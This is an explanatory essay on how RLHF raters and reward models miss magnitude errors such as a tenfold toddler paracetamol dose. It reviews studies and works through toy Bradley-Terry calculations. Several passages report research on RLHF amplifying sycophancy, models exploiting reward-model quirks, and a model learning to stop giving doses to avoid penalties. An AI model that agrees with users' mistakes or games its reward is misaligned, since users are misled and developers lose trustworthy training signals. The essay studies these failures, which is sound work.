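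A comparison value can also affect how seriously people take an error they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) reports that participants rated colour and type errors as more severe when they had visual context. The other errors in the study showed no such effect, and none of the errors involved quantities. Still, a rater with a dosing table could conceivably both notice the 1,800 mg and penalize it more heavily.

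People can still misjudge answers when they have the right information. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test marked errors in texts that models had written from data. The researchers reviewed a sample of the marks that language models had made on the same texts. In the marks they judged to be real errors, only 24% of the characters matched the crowdworkers' marks. They then checked 108 of the crowdworkers' marks and concluded that the task is hard for people and that their work varies in quality.

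Prescribers show a similar weakness. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, those who open a drug reference accept fewer wrong recommendations from software, but some still accept one after reading enough to see that it is wrong. The specialist pharmacist in Felicity's case also looked up the dose, but then misread it.

### How far expertise helps

Many of the people in these studies were laymen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues which suggests that specialists do somewhat better. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a standard category for how suspicious it looked. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

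| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to rate the image correctly, but they still rated it incorrectly more than half the time. All of them could see the image, so they didn't lack information as a layman reading about steel does. The suggestion seems to have pulled them away from their own reading of the image.

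The radiologists were judging a suggested category rather than a paragraph of prose. The review also does not give the size of the errors, so radiologists might reject a wildly wrong suggestion much more often. According to the review, readers were responding to a simulated product, and the figures can't be applied directly to practice. Still, the design resembles a rater's experience of a good model in one important way, because the system was right every time until its first error. A rater who judges one of the best current models may see hundreds of correct calculations before a misplaced decimal point.

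*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate when the AI's recommendation was wrong than when they worked without AI. The paper also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often. In the nursing simulation, however, the more experienced nurses caught fewer errors than their junior colleagues when they checked alone. Subject knowledge is probably a better criterion for choosing raters than years in the job.

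Whether a specialist notices an error also depends on what their knowledge covers. An engineer with years of experience designing steel frames would probably see at a glance that 250 kPa is absurd, but has no such feel for a toddler's dose. Even a children's doctor may have less of a feel for that dose than one would expect.

### How the question shapes the choice

RLHF assumes that a rater's choice reflects a fairly stable judgment of which answer is better. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this assumption with a method from psychology. Fifty people on Prolific read pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for their reasons showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading saying they had chosen it. Participants detected only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none.

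One participant picked a sensible answer to the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then displayed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The planet that bright is Venus. The participant defended the displayed answer for giving "specific and accurate information".

The experiment undermines the value of a rater's stated reasons. If a rater writes that they chose an answer for its accuracy, a developer can't infer that the rater checked the dose, or even that accuracy decided the choice. The 91% of swaps that went undetected is not an error rate for training data, since real rating platforms don't swap people's choices. It also doesn't measure how well people read, because participants saw only one answer on the second page and had no particular reason to suspect a trick. Some may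 have noticed and kept quiet, since nine people who reported nothing at the time described the manipulation afterwards.

Participants also agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was below the already low 63% agreement between the dataset's researchers and raters.

Raters don't always agree with themselves either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Suppose that a rater has a settled preference in each pair and votes in line with it with probability p, independently each time. The two votes then match with probability

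p² + (1 − p)²

which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. On this simple model, one vote in five goes against the rater's own preference. With only 75 comparisons the true figure could be quite different, and many of the pairs may have been close calls. The researchers found the votes for "slightly better" answers so inconsistent that they tested models only on the pairs that participants had called "much better".

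A rater who spots a thousandfold error should have a clear preference and vote consistently. A rater who misses it will judge the answers on other qualities, and the vote will also depend a fair amount on chance.

What raters do just before scoring an answer can change how much its errors affect the score. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from people who had just checked an answer for errors and from people who had only been asked how good it was. The first group's scores were more closely related to the errors in almost every category. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* instead asked participants which answer they would prefer to receive. That is a sensible question about memory and personal taste, but raters can answer it honestly without looking at the numbers in the answer.

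## From a missed error to a reward model

A rater who doesn't notice that the 1,800 mg dose is wrong still has to pick an answer, and may choose based on tone or layout. One such choice hardly affects a reward model, which learns from many thousands of choices. Whether the model learns to penalize the wrong dose depends on how often raters notice the error and how the raters who miss it choose.

### How votes become scores

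Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It converts the difference between two answers' scores into the chance that a rater prefers the first:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

Here e is about 2.718, and the formula describes an S-shaped curve called the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The chance depends only on the difference between the two scores. As *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out, adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a question doesn't change any prediction.

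Training applies the formula in reverse. If the right answer wins a share P of its comparisons with the wrong one, the difference in scores that best fits those votes is

gap = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

where ln is the natural logarithm. A positive gap means that the right answer scores higher, and a negative one means that the wrong answer does.

### An illustration with a wrong dose

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Two answers recommend paracetamol for a toddler. One gives the right dose, and the other gives ten times too much but reads better. A rater notices the error with probability d and then always picks the right answer. A rater who doesn't notice it judges the writing and picks the wrong answer with probability q. The right answer therefore wins with probability

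P = d + (1 − d)(1 − q) = 1 − q(1 − d)

The wrong answer scores higher if P is below one half, which happens whenever

d < 1 − 1 ÷ (2q)

Suppose q is 0.7, so raters who miss the error prefer the better-written answer seven times in ten. The threshold is then 0.29.

| Raters who notice the error (d) | Right answer wins (P) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | −0.85 |
| 20% | 0.44 | −0.24 |
| 29% | 0.50 | 0 |
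| 60% | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 2.59 |

The reward model here learns a penalty even if raters catch only three in ten errors, because those who notice an error all vote the same way, while those who miss it split their votes. Raters who caught errors as often as BeNEDect's participants did (64%) would be well above this threshold, but the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study, who caught at most about one in five factual errors in ordinary answers, would be below it.

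The threshold also depends on how strongly raters respond to style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a widely used set of training data. When only one answer contained a list, people had picked it 65.5% of the time. If q were 0.655, the threshold would be 24%. But those answers differed in content too. When the researchers had a model rewrite answers to add a list and change as little else as possible, reward models scored the version with the list higher 89.5% of the time, and people's preference for it was about as strong. If q were 0.9, the threshold would be 44%.

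If neither answer has an advantage in style, q is 0.5 and the threshold is zero. Any noticing at all then produces some penalty.

In this model, a rater who sees the error but forgives it counts as not having noticed. If 60% of raters see the error and half of those forgive it, d is 0.3, barely above the threshold. The model also leaves out raters who wrongly suspect the correct dose. Their votes against it would shrink the gap.

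### Noticeable errors and harmful ones

These formulas don't include how much harm an error could do. If nine in ten raters notice a spelling mistake and vote against it, the gap is 2.59. If two in ten do the same for a tenfold overdose, the gap is −0.24, and the answer with the overdose scores higher than the one with the correct dose.

Bigger errors may well get bigger penalties, since people catch a factor of 1,000 more easily than a factor of 2. The penalty would then depend on how noticeable the error is. A dose of 180 grams for a toddler looks absurd, and the parent would probably refuse to give it. A dose of 1,800 mg is less easy for the rater or the parent to notice, so the reward model would penalize it less, even though the parent is more likely to give it.

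Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make the same objection to pairwise votes in general. They compare correcting a spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected answer in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry formula assigns both improvements the same value. Developers also usually collect only one vote per pair, so they can't tell whether 60% or 99% of people would have agreed. The reward model has to estimate this from similar pairs.

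They also prove that no training method can always find the best model from such votes alone. The proof needs only two models and two questions. Model 1 answers the first question better, and model 2 answers the second better. One developer cares mostly about the first question and another mostly about the second, but they agree on which answer to each question is better. Their raters therefore produce identical votes, so a method that uses only the votes must pick the same model for both developers, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

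The theorem covers every possible set of preferences, so it doesn't show that ordinary training often chooses badly. But it is easy to imagine this happening with magnitude errors. For example, a model that corrects a lethal dose in one answer but writes two other answers that are slightly duller would lose by two votes to one.

Whitfill and Slocum instead ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements from five people, who reported that naming an amount took them roughly 6% to 10% longer than voting alone. The reward model then learns the average amount rather than the share of votes.

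In one experiment, people judged answers to three questions and then said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on votes. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on amounts favoured the preferred model 92% of the time. When the researchers trained a full chatbot on each kind of data, the two versions matched people's choices about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). The version trained on amounts did better on pairs that differed in substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse on pairs that differed in style (55.6% against 66.7%). These gains are modest, and raters stated the amounts without paying them.

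The potential benefit for magnitude errors is larger than those results suggest. Return to the toddler's dose, and suppose that a rater who notices the overdose values the right answer at $10 more. A rater who misses it would pay $1 for whichever answer reads better. With q at 0.7, the average value of the right answer over the wrong one is

10d − 0.4(1 − d)

which is positive as long as more than about 4% of raters notice the error. With votes, the threshold was 29%. One attentive rater can outweigh several who liked the writing. A rater who wrongly objects to a correct dose would also have ten times the influence, however, and an error that nobody notices still gets no penalty.

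### Three votes instead of one

Developers sometimes give each pair to three raters and keep the majority's choice. If the raters decide independently, the right answer wins with probability

P³ + 3P²(1 − P)

| Number of raters | 20% notice the error | 60% notice the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 0.36 | 0.92 |

Majority voting improves accuracy only when raters are more likely to be right than wrong. If most people would choose the overdose, adding raters makes the majority more likely to choose it. A developer who trains on all three votes separately would keep P at 0.44, which still favors the overdose, but less strongly than the majority vote does.

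It is also generous to assume that raters err independently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, distinguish errors that scatter around the right judgement from those that lean in one direction. Averaging more votes cancels out scattered errors but not a consistent lean, even if each rater decides alone. Shared working conditions can also make raters err together, so that three votes carry less information than three independent ones. They hypothesize that stress or distressing material gradually changes what raters reward, and they propose a way to test this but haven't measured the effect. The statistical argument still applies to any shared cause, including a time limit that stops every rater from checking the dose.

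### What training does with the gap

The developer next trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. To keep the model from changing too much, the developer subtracts from the score a penalty that grows as the model's answers move further from those it gave at the start. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how probable each answer is under the original and trained models.

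Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out what this training does in the ideal case. Applied to the two answers about the toddler, their result is

new odds = old odds × e^((wrong answer's score − right answer's score) ÷ penalty)

where "odds" means the chance of the wrong answer divided by the chance of the right one. Suppose that the model gives the wrong dose 10% of the time before this training, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that the penalty is 0.1. If 20% of raters notice the error, the wrong answer leads by 0.24. The odds rise by a factor of e^2.4, or about 11, and the model now gives the wrong dose about 55% of the time.

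| Raters who notice the error | Wrong doses after training |
|---|---|
| 20% | 55% |
| 25% | 23% |
| 30% | 7% |
| 40% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 0.001% |

(The model starts at 10%, q is 0.7 and the penalty is 0.1.)

Training exaggerates small majorities. The raters split 56 to 44, and the model went from giving the wrong dose occasionally to giving it most of the time. If the labels came from a majority of three such raters, the model would give the wrong dose 81% of the time. But raters who catch only 40% of the errors would nearly eliminate them from the model's answers. A modest improvement in detection could therefore matter a great deal when raters are near the threshold, though it would matter very little when they are far from it.

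The exact percentages mean little. As *Reward Bias Substitution* explains, multiplying all the scores by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty by ten, so whether a penalty of 0.1 is strong or weak depends on the scale of the scores. With a penalty of 1, the same gap would raise wrong doses only from 10% to 12%. Real training also stops well before the ideal result, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

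The starting rate also matters, since training can't amplify an error that the model never makes. If a model gives a wrong dose once in 700 answers, an elevenfold rise in the odds increases the rate to about one in 64. That would be a serious deterioration, but most answers would still be right.

A more fundamental objection is that the language model can also learn to give the right dose in a well-written answer, so it doesn't have to choose between a well-written wrong answer and a clumsy right one. If a right and a wrong answer are equally well written and 20% of raters notice the error, raters pick the right one 60% of the time. Under the same penalty, wrong doses would fall from 10% to about 0.2%. Poor detection therefore makes an error more common only if the error tends to come with something raters like.

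Errors do sometimes come with qualities that make an answer more appealing. A confident figure is more attractive than an honest "it depends", but it can be wrong by a factor of ten. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the assertive answers contained about twice as many factual errors as the cautious ones. Longer answers also contain more numbers that could be wrong. But there is no obvious reason for a misplaced decimal point to make the surrounding prose more attractive, so the more hopeful calculation is probably closer to the truth for slips of this kind.

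Shapira and colleagues tested their account on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each question in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Generating more replies made the chosen one more likely to agree with the mistake on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less likely to on the rest.

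A parent who asks "It's 1,800 mg, isn't it?" has suggested a wrong answer, and the raters may share the misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who asked the question also judges the answers, as happens when developers learn from users' ratings.

### Whether a reward model can recognise the error

All these calculations assume that the reward model can distinguish the right dose from the wrong one. For magnitude errors, this assumption is the most important and the least certain. If the reward model can't distinguish the two doses, it gives both the same score, no matter how carefully raters checked them. A rater who rejects a friendly answer because of its dose may then train the reward model only to treat friendliness as slightly bad.

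Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench* to test whether reward models notice small errors when answers also differ in style. For ordinary chat questions, they had GPT-4o write correct answers, planted factual errors in copies and had people confirm that the errors were real. They then produced each answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. This gives nine pairings of a right and a wrong answer. In the three hardest, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a reward model that responded only to substance would do well on both the hard pairings and the easy ones.

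Skywork-Reward, one of the best open reward models of the time, chose correctly in 46.6% of the hard pairings, slightly worse than guessing. It averaged about 70% over all pairings. In an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about quantum superposition, another reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 points. It gave 4.47 to an otherwise identical answer that said "entanglement" instead of "superposition", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer. If the scores followed the Bradley-Terry formula, the first two would imply that 50.2% of raters prefer the correct answer to the otherwise identical wrong one. A correct dose and an overdose that differ by one zero could easily score just as close together.

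Newer reward models do better. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 reward models and AI judges on RM-Bench. Scores on the chat questions, averaged over easy and hard pairings, ranged from 54.2% to 73.1%, with the paper's own model scoring highest. Most of the other models are small or date from 2024 or 2025. The reward models that large developers use internally may be considerably better, but the developers don't publish scores for them.

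RightDiff, the best model in that comparison, lists the differences between two answers and marks each as material, such as a factual error, or immaterial, such as length, before judging the answers. Listing the differences should help it detect a changed dose, but it must still identify the correct one. A larger model wrote example judgements for its training, and the researchers discarded any that disagreed with the human label. This is a weakness, because they would have discarded any example in which the larger model caught a wrong dose that the rater had missed.

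Easier tests can make reward models look better. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that the top models agree with human labels 94% of the time on RewardBench, an older and widely used test, and 84% of the time on its successor. They argue that these agreement rates hide a different fault, that reward models give very different scores to equally good answers. When the question asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, a Skywork reward model gave −1.3 to the answer Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, got −18.8. Differences of that size could outweigh a lead of 0.94 for the right dose.

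Their remedy is to group scores into a few levels and treat answers within a level as equally good. This made language models less likely to exploit quirks in the scores. It could help with answers about doses by removing a small advantage in style, but it could just as easily remove a small penalty for a wrong number.

Planted errors may also be easier for reward models to catch than real ones. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models had more trouble with wrong answers that a model had produced on its own than with wrong answers it had written when told to include subtle errors. But reward models can miss planted errors too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two small reward models preferred the correct answer to a version with planted factual errors only 42.6% and 38.9% of the time.

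### Tests with altered numbers

No published test appears to have compared a reward model's scores for the same answer with 180 mg and with 1,800 mg. The closest experiments are in mathematics.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied reward models that score solutions to mathematical problems. They left each solution unchanged and either removed the question, replaced it with a different one, or replaced its numbers with random ones. Removing the question changed the scores least, and replacing its numbers changed them most, particularly on school-level word problems.

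The researchers then used the scores to pick the best of 16 solutions. The chosen solutions were right 66.5% of the time on average when the scoring included the full question, and 66.1% when it left the question out. When a different reward model picked among eight solutions with the wrong question attached, accuracy was 24.0%, slightly below the 24.8% the language model achieved without any selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly check whether a solution is internally consistent and matches the question, not whether it is correct.

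The number test supports a milder conclusion. Changing the numbers in the question makes the old solution wrong, so a good reward model should change its score. The result does show that these models respond to numbers. A solution also usually repeats the figures it uses, so even a careful marker could judge it without the question. Developers trained these models on whether answers were correct, not on human votes, so the models may be more sensitive to numbers than a reward model for everyday chat.

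If reward models mainly check for consistency, they should penalize a dose that contradicts the multiplication shown in the answer more readily than "250 kPa" given for steel without any working. They may miss the same errors that raters are least able to catch.

Developers can train reward models directly on altered numbers. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried this with a 3-billion-parameter model on school-level word problems. When training considered only whether final answers agreed, the chance that a correct solution scored higher than an incorrect one was 77%. Adding solutions with corrupted numbers raised this only to 78%, but swapping numbers raised it to 84%. The reason for the difference is unclear, and the results don't separate large changes from small ones. They suggest that the choice of altered examples matters,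 and that random changes to digits may teach a reward model very little.

### When the reward model exaggerates raters' tastes

Reward models can also respond to style more strongly than the people whose votes they were trained on. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. Overall, the reward models' choices differed from the human preference in 39.4% of cases.

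Across the five features, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions (having more of the feature had a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a reward model tended to score them higher (+0.36). Disagreement was highest for jargon and vagueness, at more than 50%, and only about 15% for lists, because people liked lists too.

For the toddler's dose, the q that matters during training may therefore be higher than the q measured by watching raters. An answer full of pharmacological terms could gain more from its language than the raters intended, so the penalty for its dose would have to be larger to compensate.

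The preference for vagueness could also make training go wrong in another way. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalize vague statements less because they contain less that can be proved false. For example, the instruction "give a dose suitable for the child's weight" can't be wrong by a factor of ten. A model trained on feedback from raters who do catch wrong doses might learn to stop giving doses, which would lower its error rate but make it less useful.

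The researchers reduced the disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5% by adding training pairs in which the losing answer had an exaggerated version of one feature. A developer could do the same for doses by adding pairs in which the losing answer is identical to the winning one except for a wrong number. The reward model would then learn from labels that don't depend on anyone noticing the error, though someone would still need a correct figure to start from.

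### How much error in the votes matters

Reward models assume that people choose better answers more often, but people don't always do so. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how much harm such a mistaken assumption can do. They studied systems that infer people's goals from their actions, such as steering a spacecraft in a video game. Learning from votes is a different task, but the same question applies.

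The first result is that no matter how close the assumed behaviour is to the real behaviour, the system can infer badly wrong goals in some cases. These cases are contrived, because the person has to deviate from the assumed behaviour at exactly the actions the system observes. The second result is that if people's behaviour changes smoothly and consistently with their goals, the error in the inferred goals is at most proportional to the average error in the assumptions about people. In simulations, and in the game with real human players, small mistakes about people led to small mistakes about goals.

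The second result is less reassuring about magnitude errors than it seems, because it concerns an average. Wrong doses are rare, so a rater who judges everything well except wrong doses still behaves almost exactly as the formula assumes. A reward model trained on this rater's judgments could be accurate overall and still score 1,800 mg above 180 mg.

Wu tested the effect of mistakes on reward models by randomly reversing a known share of the votes in their training data. Reversing 16% of the votes halved the average gap in score between winning and losing answers for the smaller of two models, and reversing 33% halved it for the larger. Random reversals shrink this gap, but they don't change which answer scores higher on average unless they affect at least half the votes. If the right answer would have won 90% of the votes and a fifth are reversed at random, it still wins 74%. Missed errors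 are more dangerous than random reversals because the raters who miss them can all lean towards the better-written answer.

When Wu reversed the 30% of votes with the smallest gaps, both reward models lost nearly all their ability to tell good answers from bad. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did far less damage. Two answers that differ by a single zero probably have a small gap, unless the reward model has already learned to recognise the error.

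Researchers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it agrees with raters on pairs kept out of training. In Wu's experiment, reversing 10% of the votes lowered this agreement by only 0.9 percentage points. With 50% reversed, picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers was no better than picking at random, but the corrupted reward model's scores for its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. It also increasingly favoured longer answers, with the correlation between length and score growing from 0.16 to 0.39.

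Magnitude errors would be even harder to find this way. If one answer in 700 contains one, about 0.3% of pairs are affected, so a reward model that got all of these pairs wrong would lose at most 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. It might lose none, because the same raters voted on the pairs held out for the check. A reward model that scored the overdose higher would match the votes of raters who had missed it and be counted as correct.

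## Trials of remedies

A developer who wants ratings to penalize wrong figures can change what raters do, give AI judges tools, or score the figures directly instead of relying on votes. Researchers have tested parts of all three approaches. Most tests of people were done in hospitals, and most tests of AI judges used benchmarks that don't separate magnitude errors from other mistakes.

### Three quick checks

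One line of arithmetic is enough to expose each of the wrong answers about the toddler, the programme and the steel.

| Wrong answer | Check | Result for the wrong figure | Result for the right figure | What the rater needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 mg for a 12 kg child | Divide by the child's weight | 150 mg per kg | 15 mg per kg | The usual dose per kilogram |
| $750 billion for a US programme | Divide by about 340 million residents | About $2,200 each | About $2.20 each | A rough idea of what the programme provides |
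| 250 kPa for structural steel | Convert to MPa and look at a table of strengths | 0.25 MPa | 250 MPa | The table |

Dividing by weight is the most useful of the three. The right dose for a child varies by about a factor of ten because children's weights do, but the right dose per kilogram varies much less. A rater without a dosing table could even start from a packet of adult tablets. A dose of 1,000 mg for a 70 kg adult is about 14 mg per kilogram, so 150 looks far too high. (This shortcut is unsafe for choosing a dose, since children don't process every drug as adults do, but it is good enough to raise a suspicion.)

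The cost per resident is harder to interpret. The US public pension system costs more than $2,200 a head, so to spot the error a rater has to know that this programme is too small to cost so much. In the laboratory, rescaling prices in this way improved people's judgements only slightly.

The only arithmetic in the steel check is moving a decimal point, but the rater has to notice the "k" in "kPa" and find a table of strengths. Even a table that listed only ordinary concrete, which withstands about 30 MPa in compression, would show that steel cannot yield at 0.25 MPa.

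### Specific checklists and general reminders

A developer can tell raters to make such checks, and the wording of the instruction probably matters a lot. Canadian researchers tested two checklists with ten nurses from an outpatient chemotherapy unit. The nurses worked in a mock clinic with actors as patients, background noise and frequent interruptions. Each nurse checked 14 infusion pumps that an actor playing a colleague had programmed, seven with the unit's existing checklist and seven with a new one.

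Unlike the old one, the new checklist listed the pump settings in the same sequence as the pump's screen. It also included an instruction for the nurse to compare the patient's armband with the drug label and a general reminder to stop and ask whether the order made sense.

| Planted error | Caught with old checklist | Caught with new checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pump setting | 90% | 80% |
| Wrong patient | 15% | 80% |
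| Label did not match the order | 45% | 60% |
| Unsuitable order (a clinical decision error) | 0% | 0% |

Only the improvement for wrong patients was statistically significant. (The published count for wrong settings with the old checklist, 51 of 60, is actually 85%, which doesn't change the conclusion.) Nurses followed the armband instruction, which specified exactly what to compare with what. None of them caught an unsuitable order with either list, so the general reminder had no effect.

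The 1,800 mg dose would be an unsuitable order of this kind. The drug is right and the text is consistent, so the reader has to check the figure against their own knowledge. A rating guideline with the question "Is the answer accurate?" resembles the reminder that failed. A better instruction would be "Divide the dose by the child's weight and compare the result with this table", because the rater would then judge the dose by comparing two numbers. Nurses caught 80% to 90% of the errors that they could find by following a specific instruction.

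*Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* found a similar difference among people checking their own readings of electrocardiograms, which are traces of the heart's electrical activity. They made an average of 1.5 errors per trace. When they rechecked with a checklist, they corrected 0.27 errors per trace, less than a fifth of the total, but with a prompt to think analytically they corrected only 0.04. The checklist made them look at more of the trace, and they took longer.

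Checking the chemotherapy pumps took about two minutes with either checklist, so better wording need not take extra time. The researchers also reordered the steps so that nurses would read the pump before they knew what it should show, but this did not help. They concluded that the nurses may still have seen what they expected, but at a later step. Asking raters to work out the right dose before reading the AI answers might not help either if they then compare the two figures carelessly.

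### Calculators and dosing references

Software can do the arithmetic for the rater. In a randomised trial, 140 doctors and nurses each worked out eight doses of painkillers for children. One group used a phone app that calculates doses from age and weight, and the other used a pocket calculator and a reference book. The calculator group got 30.9% of the doses wrong, compared with 4.2% for the app group. The app also reduced the median time from 69 to 48 seconds.

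That is a large improvement, but when the researchers counted tenfold and hundredfold errors separately, they found no difference between the groups. The trial included only 1,120 calculations, so such errors may have been too rare to compare. Or the app may mostly prevent smaller mistakes, since any calculator will give a dose ten times too high if someone enters a weight of 120 kg instead of 12.0 kg.

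A second trial suggests that people need help calculating a dose as well as looking it up. Fifty-two health professionals worked out doses for 18 imaginary children. The odds of an error were 12 times as high with the official product information and a pocket calculator as with a paediatric dosing program. But when participants used the program's recommendations without its built-in calculator, they made about as many errors as with the product information. A link to a dosing table may therefore help raters less than a box on the rating page that divides the dose by the weight and shows the usual range beside the result.

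Choosing a dose that is easy to multiply can remove the need for a calculator. *What is the easier and more reliable dose calculation for iv Phenytoin* compared two standard doses of a drug for prolonged seizures, 18 and 20 mg per kilogram. The table gives the share of calculations that were off by more than 10% and the median calculation time for each dose.

| Dose | Errors without a calculator | Errors with a calculator | Time without | Time with |
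|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 mg per kg | 9.3% | 0.66% | 18 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 20 mg per kg | 0.33% | 1% | 4 seconds | 6 seconds |

Raters don't need to know the exact dose to look for tenfold errors. If they were told to reject anything above 20 mg per kilogram, they could work out in their heads that the limit for a 12 kg patient is 240 mg and reject a dose of 1,800 mg.

The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study had less than three minutes for each pair of answers, so a calculation of 4 to 18 seconds would have taken about a tenth of that time at most. But checking every number in a Wikipedia passage from BeNEDect, which has 22.6 on average, would take almost seven minutes at 18 seconds each. The instructions therefore have to tell raters which figures to check, such as doses, totals and safety limits.

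Participants in all three experiments calculated a dose themselves, but a rater sees a dose that has already been calculated and may not check the arithmetic, as nurses on real wards often don't. A calculator would help raters most if the task required them to enter a result.

### AI judges that search and calculate

AI judges can make the same checks without tiring. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Apple and the University of Cambridge that adds web search and code execution to an ordinary AI judge.

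The system first asks a language model questions about each of the two answers, for instance whether the text involves arithmetic that may need careful checking. It uses the replies to decide which tools to run. A fact checker handles long factual answers, a code checker handles programs, and a math checker handles mathematics. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary AI judge chooses between the answers. If a tool seems useful for only one answer, the system uses the ordinary judge half the time, at random.

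The fact checker splits an answer into single claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone. "Give 1,800 mg" might become "A 12 kg child with a fever should take 1,800 mg of paracetamol". It then searches the web up to three times for each claim, and a language model checks whether the results support it. The code and mathematics checkers have a model write and run short programs to test the answer. A language model then uses the question, both answers and all the tools' findings to pick the better answer.

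Findeis and colleagues tested the system on pairs with a known correct choice. They compared the system with GPT-4o, which was given either a one-line prompt or a detailed prompt that had it write its own answer first.

| Type of answer | Prompt | Correct choices without tools | Correct choices with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | One-line | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | Detailed | 78% | 80% |
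| Competition programs | Detailed | 38% | 72% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | One-line | 75% | 93% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Detailed | 88% | 93% |

The tools helped most with programs. Without them, GPT-4o did worse than guessing, probably because GPT-4 had written all the incorrect programs and GPT-4o preferred GPT-4's style. Running the code showed which program worked, regardless of style. On factual answers, the detailed prompt, which needs no tools, achieved most of the tools' gain over the one-line prompt.

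The results were much weaker on 116 school-level word problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve. The system chose correctly in about 56% of these pairs, and GPT-4o with the detailed prompt and no tools did better. On simple programs, where the ordinary judge was already right more than 97% of the time, the tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 percentage points. Findeis and colleagues suspect that running code added noise.

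In 9 of 30 examined failures on chat and safety questions, the system had used an unsuitable tool. For example, it sometimes checked the facts in two answers to a dangerous request and preferred the more accurate one, when it should have preferred the refusal. In 18 of the 30, the judge made the wrong choice with or without the tools. Giving GPT-4o access to search and code, without the steps that told it when to use them, brought no notable improvement.

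For the toddler's dose, the fact checker is probably more useful than the calculator, because it can find a dosing chart. But the language model alone determines whether a web page supports a claim, and the system does not otherwise verify the page. Fact-checking could also require many searches, as many as 60 for an answer with 20 claims and 120 for a pair of such answers. If one answer gives a wrong dose and the other contains only sympathy, the system might rate the fact checker useful for just one of them, and the random fallback would then skip it half the time.

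### How people did on the same factual answers

In one of the closest existing tests of raters, Findeis and colleagues also collected judgements from three human annotators on the long factual answers. A model had written two answers to each of 100 questions. The researchers planted one to three errors, such as wrong numbers, names or dates, in one answer of each pair without changing the style. The annotators called 18% of the pairs ties and picked the more accurate answer in 76.8% of the rest.

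Across all the pairs, the annotators therefore chose the right answer 63% of the time and the wrong one 19% of the time. If those who missed the error but still chose were equally likely to pick either answer, they also picked the right one by luck 19% of the time. That leaves about 44% of cases in which an annotator noticed the error. In the earlier example of the toddler's dose, a reward model learned a penalty if more than 29% of raters noticed the error, so 44% would be enough.

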